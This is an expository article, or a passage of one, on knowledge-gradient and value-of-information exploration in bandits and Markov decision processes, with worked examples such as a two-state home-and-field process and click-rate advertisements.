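# Knowledge-gradient and value-of-information exploration in Markov decision processes

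## Markov decision processes with unknown rewards and transitions

Value-of-information exploration is a family of methods for choosing actions in an environment that the decision-maker, or agent, only partly understands. Each action yields an immediate reward, and its outcome may improve later decisions. The methods estimate the value of that improvement in the same units as the reward, so the agent can add the two and compare actions by the total. The knowledge gradient is the variant that estimates the value of exactly one more observation. Both ideas are simplest for a single choice among a few alternatives and become harder to apply in a Markov decision process, where an action also changes which choices the agent faces next.

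### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent sees the current state s, picks an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state s′. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of each next state, and R(s, a) is the average reward. The process is "Markov" because both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) illustrate the model with an online shop. The state describes a customer and the contents of the cart, the action is the product that the retailer suggests, and the customer's reaction (adding a product, browsing on, checking out) produces the next state. The reward is the profit at checkout. The retailer could calculate the best suggestions if it knew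 how customers react, but in practice it has to learn this by making suggestions.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Ranking policies requires a single number for each stream of rewards, usually the discounted sum. This sum multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

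The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest of its action values. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, so an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, but value iteration solves it. The procedure starts from any guess at V, computes the right-hand side, takes the best action value in each state as the new V, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An optimal policy then takes an action with the highest Q in every state. This computation is routine in a tabular problem, which has few enough states and actions for each pair to have its own entry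 in a table.

### The home-and-field process

Two states are enough to show what changes when the agent does not know one of the rewards.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | 1 | Home |
| Home | Go | 0 | Field |
| Field | Work | noisy, with unknown mean | Field |
| Field | Return | 0 | Home |

The agent knows everything in the table except the mean reward of Work. Its belief about that mean is a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. Under this belief, the probability that the mean exceeds 1 is about 0.34. Each observed reward is the true mean plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, twice that of the belief, so a single reward is weak evidence about the mean. The discount factor is 0.99.

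The agent learns nothing about the field while it is at home. To learn about Work, it has to give up a safe income. On a round trip with one step of work in the middle, it gives up three steps of that income for one uncertain payment.

### Acting on current estimates

The obvious rule, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, is to act as if the current estimates were true. The agent solves the MDP defined by its estimates, takes the best action, updates the estimates with what it observes, and solves again. This fails immediately in the home-and-field process. The estimated reward for Work is 0.8 and the reward for Stay is 1, so the agent stays. Staying teaches it nothing about Work, so the estimate never changes. If the true reward for Work is 1.5, the agent loses 0.5 at every step forever.

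Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the rule to a 1965 report by Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller, who had already raised the objection that a very good policy which looks bad at first may never be tried, and so never be found to be good. Duff and Barto connect this with the problem called identifiability in control theory, where the agent's own policy can lead to the same events whether its beliefs are true or false. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about coverage, noting that an agent visiting only part of its environment can base its decisions only on that part.

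Most of the exact results concern bandit problems, in which there is a single state and the agent chooses repeatedly among actions ("arms") with unknown mean rewards. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the classic failure of a greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the highest average reward so far. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the agent starts by trying each arm once. If the best arm returns 0 and another returns 1, the agent never tries the best arm again, because the other arm's average can fall but never reach 0. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example in which the agent gets stuck this way with probability 1/4, and attributes the failure to partial feedback. If the agent could see every action's reward in each round, greedy choice would amount to ordinary statistical fitting.

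A correct prior does not solve the problem. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) consider two arms with mean rewards between 0 and 1, drawn from a prior that the agent knows. Suppose arm 1 has the higher prior mean, by a margin Δ. An agent that always takes the arm with the higher posterior mean will, with probability at least Δ, never try arm 2. The proof tracks the agent's expected difference between the arms (arm 1 minus arm 2) until it first picks arm 2, or until the end if it never does. A Bayesian agent's expectations do not drift on average, so the average of this difference at the stopping point is still Δ. The difference is zero or negative if the agent has switched, and it can never exceed 1, so its average can equal Δ only if the agent fails to switch with probability at least Δ. With prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent has at least a 10%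 chance of never sampling arm 2, however long it plays. In the home-and-field process the probability is 1, because Stay always gives exactly the reward the agent expects, so the agent never lowers its estimate of Stay.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo characterise when a greedy agent can fall into this trap. They define a decoy as a wrong model whose recommended action is worse than the truly best one but yields exactly the reward the model predicts. When Work really yields 1.5, the model in which it yields 0.8 is a decoy that recommends staying at home. For finite classes of models, they prove that a greedy agent can settle on a decoy for ever if one exists, and that otherwise its total shortfall against the best action grows only logarithmically with time. They extend the result to episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent repeatedly restarts the task. The probability of getting stuck may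 be very small, and greedy choice does succeed in some structured problems. For example, if the means of two arms add up to a known number, sampling one arm also gives information about the other. A table of separate unknown entries lacks this structure, so observing one entry doesn't help the agent estimate the rest.

### Keeping a posterior in a table

To estimate the value of information, an agent needs to know how wrong its best guess about the MDP might be. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible MDPs, called the prior before it makes any observations and the posterior afterward. If the agent treats the unknown rewards and transitions as independent across states and actions, it can store the posterior in a table with a few numbers for each state and action.

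For transitions, the convenient choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which describes beliefs about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The agent stores a count φ(s, a, s′) for each possible next state s′. Its predicted probability of s′ is that count divided by the sum of the counts for (s, a). After each transition, the agent adds 1 to the matching count. Suppose the retailer in the online shop starts with a count of 1 for each of "adds the product", "browses on" and "checks out". If one customer adds the product, the counts become 2, 1 and 1, and the predicted probabilities change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The starting counts also determine how much each observation changes the predictions. If they had summed to 100, a single customer would have shifted each prediction by less than 0.01.

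For a mean reward, a normal belief works in much the same way. Let the belief have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let the observation noise have a known standard deviation τ. It helps to count in precisions, a precision being 1 divided by a variance. After a reward r,

new precision = 1/σ² + 1/τ²

new mean = (m/σ² + r/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

The new mean is an average of the old mean and the observation, weighted by their precisions. For Work, the belief has precision 1/0.25 = 4 and a single payment has precision 1. If the first payment is 1.3, the new mean is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.3)/5 = 0.9. The new precision is 5 whatever the payment is, so the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. The agent can therefore work out before it leaves home how sure it will be after any number of payments, although the mean will depend on their values.

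Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues list a Beta prior (the Dirichlet with two outcomes) for rewards of 0 or 1, and a Dirichlet prior for rewards from a small set of values. If the agent does not know the noise level, it also needs a prior for that. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that a uniform prior can drive the estimated noise to zero.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

An agent that has a posterior can turn learning into planning by enlarging the state from the physical state s to the pair (s, b), where b is its current posterior. Duff and Barto credit this idea to Bellman and Kalaba (1959), who called the pair a hyperstate. The resulting model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the usual reference for it is Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002).

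Its transitions follow from the update rules. If only the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent moves from (s, φ) to (s′, φ′) with probability φ(s, a, s′) divided by the sum of the counts for (s, a), and φ′ is simply φ with 1 added to the count for that transition. If rewards are unknown as well, the reward the agent receives also shifts the belief. The Bellman equation keeps its shape:

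V(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

The expectation E is over the reward r and next state s′ under the belief b, and b′ is the posterior given both. The solution is the Bayes-adaptive value, the expected reward of the best plan that accounts for what the agent will learn.

In the home-and-field process, the enlarged state consists of the location and the mean and precision of the belief about Work. From (home, 0.8, 4), Stay changes nothing and Go changes only the location. Work changes only the belief. For example, a payment of 1.3 changes the state from (field, 0.8, 4) to (field, 0.9, 5). A policy over these triples can express plans that a policy over the two physical states cannot, such as going to the field, working ten times, and returning home if the estimate is still low.

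The agent knows how the enlarged process works. It cannot predict which reward will come, but it has a probability for each and knows how its belief would change in response. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, conclude that a Bayesian agent faces no dilemma between exploring and exploiting, since it just follows an optimal plan. That is true of the agent's objective, but computing the plan still requires weighing reward against information at every branch. The plan is also optimal only relative to the prior. It will usually earn less than the best policy for the true MDP, because the agent may have to use some actions to find out which MDP it is in.

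### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The equation is impractical to solve except in tiny cases. In an MDP where every state can follow every other, each further step of planning multiplies the number of reachable hyperstates by the number of physical states. With five states and twenty steps, that makes about 95 trillion, not counting alternative actions. Merging histories that differ only in the order of their transitions lowers the total, because they end in the same counts, but it is still unmanageable. With normal beliefs, the posterior mean can take any real value, so the number of possible successors is infinite after one step.

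Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues separate three obstacles: maintaining a posterior, averaging over it to get predictions, and planning over all the beliefs that might arise. The tables of counts and normal beliefs handle the first two with a little arithmetic, but planning remains difficult. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that an exact solution is possible from one given state and set of counts, but only for a small number of steps. Planning can also be hard when there are only finitely many candidate models. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Steimle and colleagues that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard when the true MDP comes from a known finite list and the agent has to act without being told which one it is. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that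 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

Bandits with independent arms are the main exception. They have no physical state to track, and an optimal agent can compute a separate number for each arm, the Gittins index, and play the arm with the largest. The home-and-field process is small enough to solve numerically to good accuracy. Most other problems require an approximation. One option is to hold the belief fixed while planning, as in the mean MDP, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as simple yet effective. Used alone, this brings back the trap of certainty equivalence. Another option is to search a limited tree of possible futures. Value-of-information rules fall between these two. They compute action values from the current posterior, which takes little computation, and add an estimate of what an observation would be worth.

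### Learning before a choice and learning while rewards count

The value of an observation depends on when rewards begin to count. Duff and Barto describe an agent that divides twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias, aiming to get as many heads as possible. Each time the agent flips the coin that looks worse, it gives up some expected heads, which it has to recover on the remaining flips. No decisions follow the twentieth flip, so information from that flip has no value and the agent should choose the coin that looks better.

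Now suppose the agent is rewarded only for naming the better coin after the twenty flips, and not for heads along the way. It should then choose every flip, including the last, for its information, and may well use most of them on whichever coin it knows least about. Laboratory tests before a product launch and simulations before a design is finalized have this form.

In the home-and-field process, rewards count from the first step. Each time the agent goes to observe Work, it gives up the reward it could have collected at home in the meantime, including during the walk. But if Work turns out to yield 1.5 per step, the extra half unit per step is worth a total of 50 at a discount factor of 0.99.

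## The knowledge gradient for one choice and for repeated choices

An observation of Work in the home-and-field process is worth less than the 50 units at stake, because the agent does not know that Work yields 1.5, and seeing one reward may not change its behaviour. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) measured the value of information by how much it improves, on average, the decision that follows. If no possible result would change the decision, the observation is worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it.

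### What a spy's report is worth

In Howard's example, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells, a construction company bids for a government contract. Every bidder submits a sealed price, and the lowest wins. The company wants to know how much to pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid.

Suppose the company's building cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2 million. Without the spy, the best bid is 1.25 million. It wins with probability 3/8 and earns an average profit of 750,000 when it wins, so the expected profit is about 281,000. With the spy's report, the company bids just under the lowest rival bid if that bid is above 500,000, the company's average cost, and otherwise does not bid. Its expected profit rises to about 562,000. The report is therefore worth about 281,000, which is the most the company should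 pay for it.

By the same arithmetic, an exact figure for the company's own cost is worth only about 10,400, because it would shift the bid just a little. Both reports together are worth about 302,000, which is roughly 10,400 more than the sum of their separate values. A company that knows both numbers wins every contract that would make a profit and no others. If it knows only its own cost, it never takes a loss but sometimes bids too high and misses a profitable contract. If it knows only the rival's bid, it sometimes wins a contract that costs more to build than it pays. So the value of a set of findings is not, in general, the sum of their separate values. Several of the knowledge gradient's failures arise because it values observations one at a time.

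### Perfect information, samples and a single observation

Now let the decision be a choice among several alternatives with unknown mean rewards, where the agent wants the largest mean. Write m_b for its current posterior mean for alternative b. If the agent chooses at once, it expects to get the largest of these, max m_b. If it sees some data first, its posterior means move to new values m_b′ and it picks the largest of those. The value of the data is the expected difference:

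E[ max m_b′ ] − max m_b

The knowledge gradient is never negative, because the agent can always keep its original choice and a Bayesian agent expects its estimate of that choice's mean to stay the same on average.

Three quantities in this literature come from using different data in this expression. The expected value of sample information uses a stated set of noisy observations. The knowledge gradient (KG) of alternative a uses exactly one more observation of a. The value of perfect information (VPI) about a uses the exact mean of a. Gross, in *Value of Information*, describes perfect information as the forecasts of a clairvoyant who is always correct.

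KG cannot exceed VPI when the agent's beliefs about the alternatives are independent. An agent that knew the exact mean of a could add random noise like that in a real observation, then act as it would have acted on that observation. The exact mean therefore supports every plan that the noisy observation supports, as well as better ones. Independence matters because it ensures that the observation changes only the estimate for a. If beliefs are correlated, the observation also shifts the estimates of other alternatives, and the bound holds only if the agent includes such shifts when it computes VPI.

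### The formula for normal beliefs

With normal beliefs the expectation has a closed form. It needs one new quantity, the standard deviation s of the change in the posterior mean. Before the observation, the agent does not know where its estimate will move, but it knows how far it is likely to move. The variance of that movement equals the variance that the observation removes from the belief. For a belief with standard deviation σ and noise with standard deviation τ, this gives

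s² = σ² − 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²), or equivalently s = σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

Let a be an alternative that currently trails the best rival by a gap Δ. Its new mean is m_a + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The agent switches to a only if sZ exceeds Δ, and then gains the excess. The expected gain is the average of sZ − Δ over the cases where that is positive, which works out as

KG = s · f(z), with z = −Δ/s and f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

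Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If a is instead the current leader, the agent gains when a drops below the runner-up. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the same formula applies, with Δ now a's lead over the runner-up.

For Work, the belief has variance 0.25 before a payment and 0.2 after it, so s is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. The best alternative is Stay, with a known reward of 1, so the gap is 0.2 and z is about −0.894. This gives f(z) ≈ 0.1015 and KG ≈ 0.0227. After a payment r, the new mean (4 × 0.8 + r)/5 exceeds 1 only if r is above 1.8. This happens with probability about 0.19, and the new mean then exceeds 1 by about 0.12 on average.

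VPI uses the same formula with s replaced by σ, because learning the exact mean removes all of the variance. With σ = 0.5, z is −0.4 and VPI is about 0.115, five times KG. The value of observing several payments lies between KG and VPI, at about 0.063 for four payments, 0.087 for ten and 0.112 for a hundred. Here each further payment adds less than the one before, but with noisier observations or wider gaps, the first payment can add almost nothing and later ones can add much more.

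The formula also shows why less noise always raises KG. For a fixed gap Δ, the derivative of s·f(−Δ/s) with respect to s is φ(Δ/s), which is positive. KG therefore rises whenever an observation can move the estimate further, as it can when there is less noise.

### Measuring before a single decision

Researchers first used the knowledge gradient for ranking and selection problems, in which the agent takes all its measurements before making a single decision. *Bayesian look ahead one stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (Gupta and Miescke, 1996) proposed the rule. It drew little attention until *A knowledge-gradient policy for sequential information collection* (Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, 2008) gave it its present name and worked out its theory.

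The agent computes KG for every alternative, measures the one with the highest KG, updates the belief and repeats until the measurements run out. Then it picks the alternative with the highest posterior mean. Measurements count only for the information they provide, so a known reward such as Stay has a KG of zero and the agent never measures it. Suppose a third alternative had mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2, with the same measurement noise. Its mean is closer to the best than Work's is, but the agent already knows a good deal about it, and a single observation would rarely raise its posterior mean above 1. Its KG is about 0.00007, roughly 300 times smaller than Work's.

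Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved two main optimality results for the KG rule, assuming independent normal beliefs and a known noise variance shared by all the alternatives. The rule is optimal when one measurement remains, because KG is by definition the exact value of the last measurement. It is also optimal in the limit of many measurements, meaning that the agent ends up choosing as well as if it knew every mean. If the agent stopped measuring an uncertain alternative, the KG of that alternative would stay above zero while the KG of those it kept measuring shrank towards zero. The neglected alternative would eventually have the highest KG, and the rule would measure it again.

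Measuring every alternative in turn also finds the best one eventually, so the limit result shows only that the rule does not get stuck on a worse alternative. For finite budgets of more than one measurement, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik showed that the rule is optimal in some special cases and bounded its loss in the others. Both results assume that measurements carry no penalty and that only the final choice counts, so they do not apply to an agent that collects rewards while it learns.

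### Correlated beliefs

In many problems, observing one alternative also gives information about others. Similar drugs, for example, tend to have similar effects. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2009) extended the method to this case in *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*. The paper later won a test-of-time award, and the award citation in *The Knowledge Gradient* credits it with starting a line of research that still continues.

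A single observation now moves all the posterior means together. The mean of alternative b becomes m_b + s_b Z, where Z is a random number shared by all the alternatives and s_b is the covariance between b and the measured alternative, divided by √(σ² + τ²). Each mean is a straight line when plotted against Z. The agent will choose the alternative whose line is highest, so KG is the height of the highest line, averaged over Z, minus the highest current mean. An algorithm computes KG by finding the values of Z where the highest line changes and summing the normal formula over the resulting intervals.

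Suppose the field offered a second job with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent's beliefs about the two jobs had a correlation of 0.8. A payment from Work would then shift the estimate for the second job by 80% as much as the estimate for Work. The KG of Work would rise from 0.0227 to about 0.032, and nearly all of that value would come from cases where the agent then takes the second job. Even if the mean for Work were −1, so that Work had no realistic chance of becoming the best action, its KG would still be about 0.032. A VPI that counted only changes in the estimate for Work would be below 0.00001 in that case. VPI is therefore guaranteed to bound KG only if the beliefs about different actions are independent or VPI counts the changes in every action's estimate.

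### Expected improvement

The method most similar to KG is expected improvement, which Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) popularized in *Efficient global optimization of expensive black-box functions*. It scores an alternative by the average amount by which its true value exceeds the best value found so far, counting shortfalls as zero. With normal beliefs, the score is σ·f(z), where z is the alternative's mean minus the current best value, divided by σ.

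The expected improvement of Work is 0.115, the same as its VPI. This form of expected improvement assumes that a measurement reveals the true value. If observations have no noise and beliefs are independent, that assumption is correct, and KG equals expected improvement for every alternative other than the leader. With noise, the two scores differ. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 2 lowers the KG of Work from 0.0227 to 0.0025 but leaves its expected improvement at 0.115.

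KG and expected improvement also treat the leading alternative differently. Suppose the mean for Work is 1.2, so that it leads Stay by 0.2. Its KG is again 0.0227, because the observation is useful only if it makes the agent switch to Stay. If the agent takes the leader's own mean as the best value so far, the expected improvement of Work is 0.5 × f(0), or about 0.2, because the true mean could well be higher than 1.2. A higher mean would not change a final choice that already favours Work, so it adds nothing to KG. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, call this kind of score optimistic and regard KG as the more detailed method. They also suspect that the optimism helps expected improvement avoid an error that KG makes once rewards count, though they did not test this.

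### When every observation also earns a reward

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier (2012), in *The knowledge gradient algorithm for a general class of online learning problems*, adapted KG to bandits, where each play yields both a reward and information. At each play, their agent assumes that it will learn nothing from later plays and will stick with whichever arm has the highest posterior mean after this one.

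Under this assumption the total for playing arm a now is easy to write down. The agent expects m_a at once, and then H times the best mean it will have after the observation, where H is the weight of all later plays together:

m_a + H · E[ max m_b′ ] = m_a + H · max m_b + H · KG_a

The middle term on the right is the same for every arm, so the agent can drop it and choose the arm with the highest score:

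score of a = m_a + H · KG_a

Without discounting, H is the number of plays left after the current one. With discounting and infinitely many plays, H = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). With discounting and N plays left after the current one, H = γ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

If we remove the walk from the home-and-field example, the agent can pick Stay or Work at every step. Stay scores 1 because its reward is known. Work scores 0.8 + 0.0227H, which exceeds 1 when H is greater than 8.8. The agent therefore tries Work if at least nine plays remain after the present one and otherwise picks Stay, whereas the greedy agent never tries Work. With endless play and a discount factor of 0.99, H is 99 and Work scores about 3.05, so the agent tries it.

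The rule also determines when the agent gives up on Work. At H = 99, the agent keeps working as long as its estimate is less than about 1.72 times s below the value of Stay, and s shrinks with every payment. Before the first payment, the agent would try Work at any estimate above 0.62. The threshold rises to 0.88 after ten payments and 0.98 after a hundred. Once the agent goes back to Stay, it learns nothing more about Work and never returns to it. An optimal agent can also abandon a good arm this way, but it keeps working at lower estimates because it also counts what it could learn from payments after the next one.

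Edwards and colleagues describe the KG rule as one step of policy improvement, in which an agent works out the value of each possible first action followed by a simple policy, then takes the best action. The simple policy here is to commit permanently to the arm that currently looks best. The KG rule therefore earns at least as much, on average under the prior, as committing at the start. It is not guaranteed to match a greedy agent, which keeps updating its estimates and may change arms, and in some problems the greedy agent earns more.

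Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier tested the rule on bandits with normal rewards over 50 plays. They mainly compared it with what they called the state of the art, an approximation to the Gittins index that Chick and Gans had published in 2009. KG performed well against this approximation and beat a range of simpler rules. However, the test favored KG more than it appears to. The Gittins index assumes endless discounted play, but the experiment had a fixed end and no discounting, so the experimenters had to tune the discount factor. An agent with a fixed end should explore less as the end approaches. KG does this automatically through H, but a rule with a fixed discount factor does not. The approximation also turned out to be poor early in a run, when the agent has few observations.

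### Choosing an arm that is worse in both respects

All these tests used normal rewards. Edwards and colleagues studied other reward distributions and found that the online rule can choose a dominated arm. They say that one arm dominates another if it has a higher posterior mean and the agent has less information about it. The dominating arm has a higher expected immediate reward and leaves more to learn, so the Gittins index policy never prefers the dominated arm.

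For example, an agent chooses between two advertisements and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its counts, including those from its prior, are as follows.

| Advertisement | Clicks | Non-clicks | Estimated click rate | Estimate after a click | Estimate after no click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

A dominates B, but the KG of A is zero. Showing A once more cannot make B look better, because even without a click A's estimate falls only to 1/4, the same as B's. A click on B would raise its estimate to 2/5, which is 1/15 above A's. The agent gives that click a probability of 1/4, so the KG of B is 1/60. A scores 1/3 and B scores 1/4 + H/60, so the agent shows B whenever H is above 5. With endless play, H is above 5 when the discount factor is above 5/6. At a discount factor of 0.99, A scores 0.33 and B scores 1.9.

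If nobody clicks on B, the agent moves to A, which is reasonable. But if somebody does click, the agent still moves to A at any H above 2, leaving the advertisement that has just succeeded. B now leads with 2/5, and a single failure would only bring it back level with A, so the KG of B has dropped to zero. A click on A would lift A to 1/2, and the KG of A is now 1/30. Berry and Fristedt showed in their 1985 book *Bandit Problems* that an optimal policy for rewards of 0 or 1 never does this, because an arm that was the right choice remains the right choice after it succeeds.

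This happens because KG counts an observation only if it could change the decision, which takes a bad result for the leading arm and a good result for any other. When rewards have a lower limit, one bad result can lower an estimate only so much. If an advertisement has 1 click in 10 showings, another click raises its estimate by 0.082, but another failure lowers it by only 0.009. A leader with a low click rate will therefore rarely lose its lead after a single failure, so its KG is zero or close to it, while a single click can put a trailing arm ahead. The agent still has much to learn about the leader, since a run of failures would end its lead, but KG leaves this out because it is based on only the next observation.

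Edwards and colleagues prove that whenever rewards have a lower limit, the rule picks a dominated arm under some beliefs if future rewards have enough weight. The result covers exponentially distributed rewards, such as waiting times, which cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose the leading arm has a mean of 2, based on the equivalent of three observations. A reward of zero would lower the mean to 1.5, so the leader has a KG of zero if no rival is above 1.5, while every rival has a positive KG. Ding and Ryzhov (2016) showed in *Optimal learning with non-Gaussian rewards* that when the agent only measures, the KG rule may never measure the leading arm. The guarantee of learning every mean in the limit therefore does not extend to non-normal rewards. In the online version, the agent eventually returns to the leader because the KG of the other arms falls towards zero and the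 leader has a higher mean.

The problem does not arise with normal rewards. A normal reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, and the belief moves symmetrically, so when two arms have equal noise, the less-known one always has the higher KG.

### Three ways to correct the score

Edwards and colleagues propose three fixes. The simplest, non-dominated KG, keeps the scores unchanged but forbids the agent from choosing a dominated arm. In the example, B is dominated, so the agent shows A.

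Positive KG scores the leader, like its rivals, by how much its estimate might rise. It considers whether the leader's estimate would rise by more than its lead over the runner-up, instead of whether it would fall by more than that lead. A leads B by 1/12, so the agent sets a mark 1/12 above A's estimate, at 5/12. A click, which has probability 1/3, would raise A's estimate to 1/2, which is 1/12 above the mark. A's adjusted value is therefore 1/3 × 1/12 = 1/36, larger than B's 1/60, and the agent shows A. The adjustment has no strict justification as a value of information, since a rise in the leader's estimate changes no decision. It works because it scores the leader and its rivals on the same side of a skewed distribution.

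The third repair, which they call KG-index, uses the one-observation assumption to approximate the Gittins index. The agent looks at one arm at a time and compares it with an imaginary safe income λ. It may play the arm once, and must then choose for good between the arm and the safe income. The index is the λ at which it would be indifferent to trying the arm:

λ = m + H · E[ max(m′ − λ, 0) ]

At a discount factor of 0.99, the KG-index is about 0.495 for A and 0.394 for B, so the agent shows A. For Work it is about 1.18, well above the safe income of 1. The Gittins index is defined the same way but without the restriction to one trial. Removing that restriction cannot make an arm less valuable, so the KG-index never exceeds the Gittins index. With one uncertain arm and one known reward, the KG-index and the original rule lead to the same decisions. They differ when several arms are uncertain,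 because an arm's original score depends on the other arms and its KG-index does not.

Computing each option's index without reference to the other options also saves computation. An agent that has to choose five of twenty advertisements to show at once can compute twenty indices and take the five highest. With the original KG, it has to evaluate all 15,504 sets of five, each with 32 possible patterns of clicks.

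To compare the rules, Edwards and colleagues drew the true means from the agent's own prior and measured how much each rule lost relative to the Gittins policy. They computed the losses exactly for two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and estimated them for other problems using 160,000 simulations each. With two such arms, uniform priors and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99, greedy choice lost between 0.64% and 1.77%, and KG and all its variants lost less. Non-dominated KG and positive KG both improved on the original KG. With ten arms the three performed almost identically, because at least one arm usually has an estimate above one half, and the agent chooses that arm over the dominated ones.

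Edwards and colleagues tested the effect of low success rates at a discount factor of 0.98, varying the prior from one in which all click rates are equally likely to one with an average rate of 1/11. As the average fell, the original KG deteriorated until it did worse than greedy choice, with both two and ten arms. Forbidding dominated arms recovered much of the loss, and positive KG recovered more, so the asymmetry must also cause errors that do not involve dominated arms. The KG-index did well throughout. They conclude that the unmodified rule is unlikely to work well in direct mail and web advertising, where response rates are low. With exponential rewards, the KG-index again performed best, with positive KG close behind.

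The repaired rules are all still short-sighted. As the discount factor approaches 1, the original rule and the KG-index both become too greedy, because they undervalue observations that would matter only in combination with later ones. For discount factors at the high end of the range, an older approximation to the Gittins index by Brezzi and Lai (2002) did best on problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

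### Normal rewards and correlated arms in later tests

For normal rewards, KG never plays a dominated arm, but it is still not optimal. Edwards and colleagues compared how large a lead a well-known arm needs before each policy chooses it over a less-known one. With noise of standard deviation 1, a discount factor of 0.95, and prior beliefs worth one observation for one arm and two for the other, the formula above implies that KG plays the less-known arm unless the other leads by about 0.80. The optimal policy switches at a smaller lead, so here KG explores too much. In other states it explores too little, because its scores change too little with how much the agent knows about the better-known arm.

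The excess exploration causes a milder version of leaving a winner, in which the agent switches arms after a good reward. Suppose the less-known arm has an estimated mean of 0 and the other has 0.7. The KG rule plays the less-known arm, and a reward of 1.2 raises its estimated mean to 0.6. The arm's Gittins index also rises, so an optimal agent that had chosen this arm would play it again. The KG agent now knows both arms equally well, so it switches to the one with the higher estimated mean. Edwards and colleagues proved that KG and both published approximations to the Gittins index can switch in this way. They conjecture that the KG-index never does.

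In simulations with ten normal arms, no rule performed best in every setting. The KG-index did well at a discount factor of 0.9 and less well at 0.99. KG and the KG-index did well when observations were precise, because one observation then removes most of the uncertainty. They also did well when observations were so noisy that learning had little value and greedy choice was nearly right. They were weakest in between, roughly where the noise variance was one to ten times the prior variance. Work, whose noise variance is four times its belief variance, falls within this range. The Chick and Gans approximation, which had served as the benchmark in 2012, lost more than 38% in the worst setting, with precise observations and a discount factor of 0.9.

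For problems with a fixed number of plays, Edwards and colleagues gave the Brezzi and Lai approximation a discount factor that changes with time. With T plays left, including the present one, the factor is (T − 1)/T, so in a run of 50 plays it starts at 0.98 and falls to zero on the last. This removes the disadvantage the approximation had in the 2012 comparison. When the noise variance equalled the prior variance, KG, the KG-index and the adjusted approximation performed almost equally well, with KG slightly ahead of the KG-index for runs of 60 plays or more. When observations were more precise, the adjusted approximation did very badly, unlike the two KG rules.

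KG was expected to have a clear advantage when arms are correlated, because the Gittins index cannot represent what one arm reveals about another. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier had reported that KG outperformed many other rules in this case, but Edwards and colleagues judged the evidence mixed. They ran their own test with ten arms whose correlations fell with distance. The correlation between neighbouring arms was 0.95 in the most correlated version and 0.37 in the least. Every agent updated its beliefs using the correct correlations. One KG agent also used them to choose arms, while the other agents chose as if the arms were independent.

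The full version of KG did clearly worse than the version that ignored correlations when choosing. The exact Gittins index, which is no longer optimal in this setting, beat them both. The full version also takes far longer to compute, and its computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of arms. Edwards and colleagues could not explain the result. They note that arms become less correlated as the agent learns, so correlations matter mainly early on, and that a rule's general tendency to explore too much or too little can hide the effect of using them. Ten arms is also a small number, and one observation can provide more information in total when there are hundreds. However, agents that ignored the correlations when updating their beliefs did much worse in every case.

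## Action values computed from a posterior

To choose among bandit arms, an agent needs the posterior mean of each arm's reward. In an MDP, it has to compare action values, which depend on every reward and transition it might encounter later. An agent with a posterior can combine averaging with planning in three ways. Each produces values that are "optimal given the posterior" in some sense, but the values differ, and sometimes the recommended actions do too.

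### Averaging before, after or during planning

The mean-model action value comes from averaging first. The agent replaces every unknown reward and transition probability with its posterior mean and solves the resulting MDP:

Q(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The bars mark posterior means. One run of value iteration is enough, and an agent that follows these values is practising certainty equivalence.

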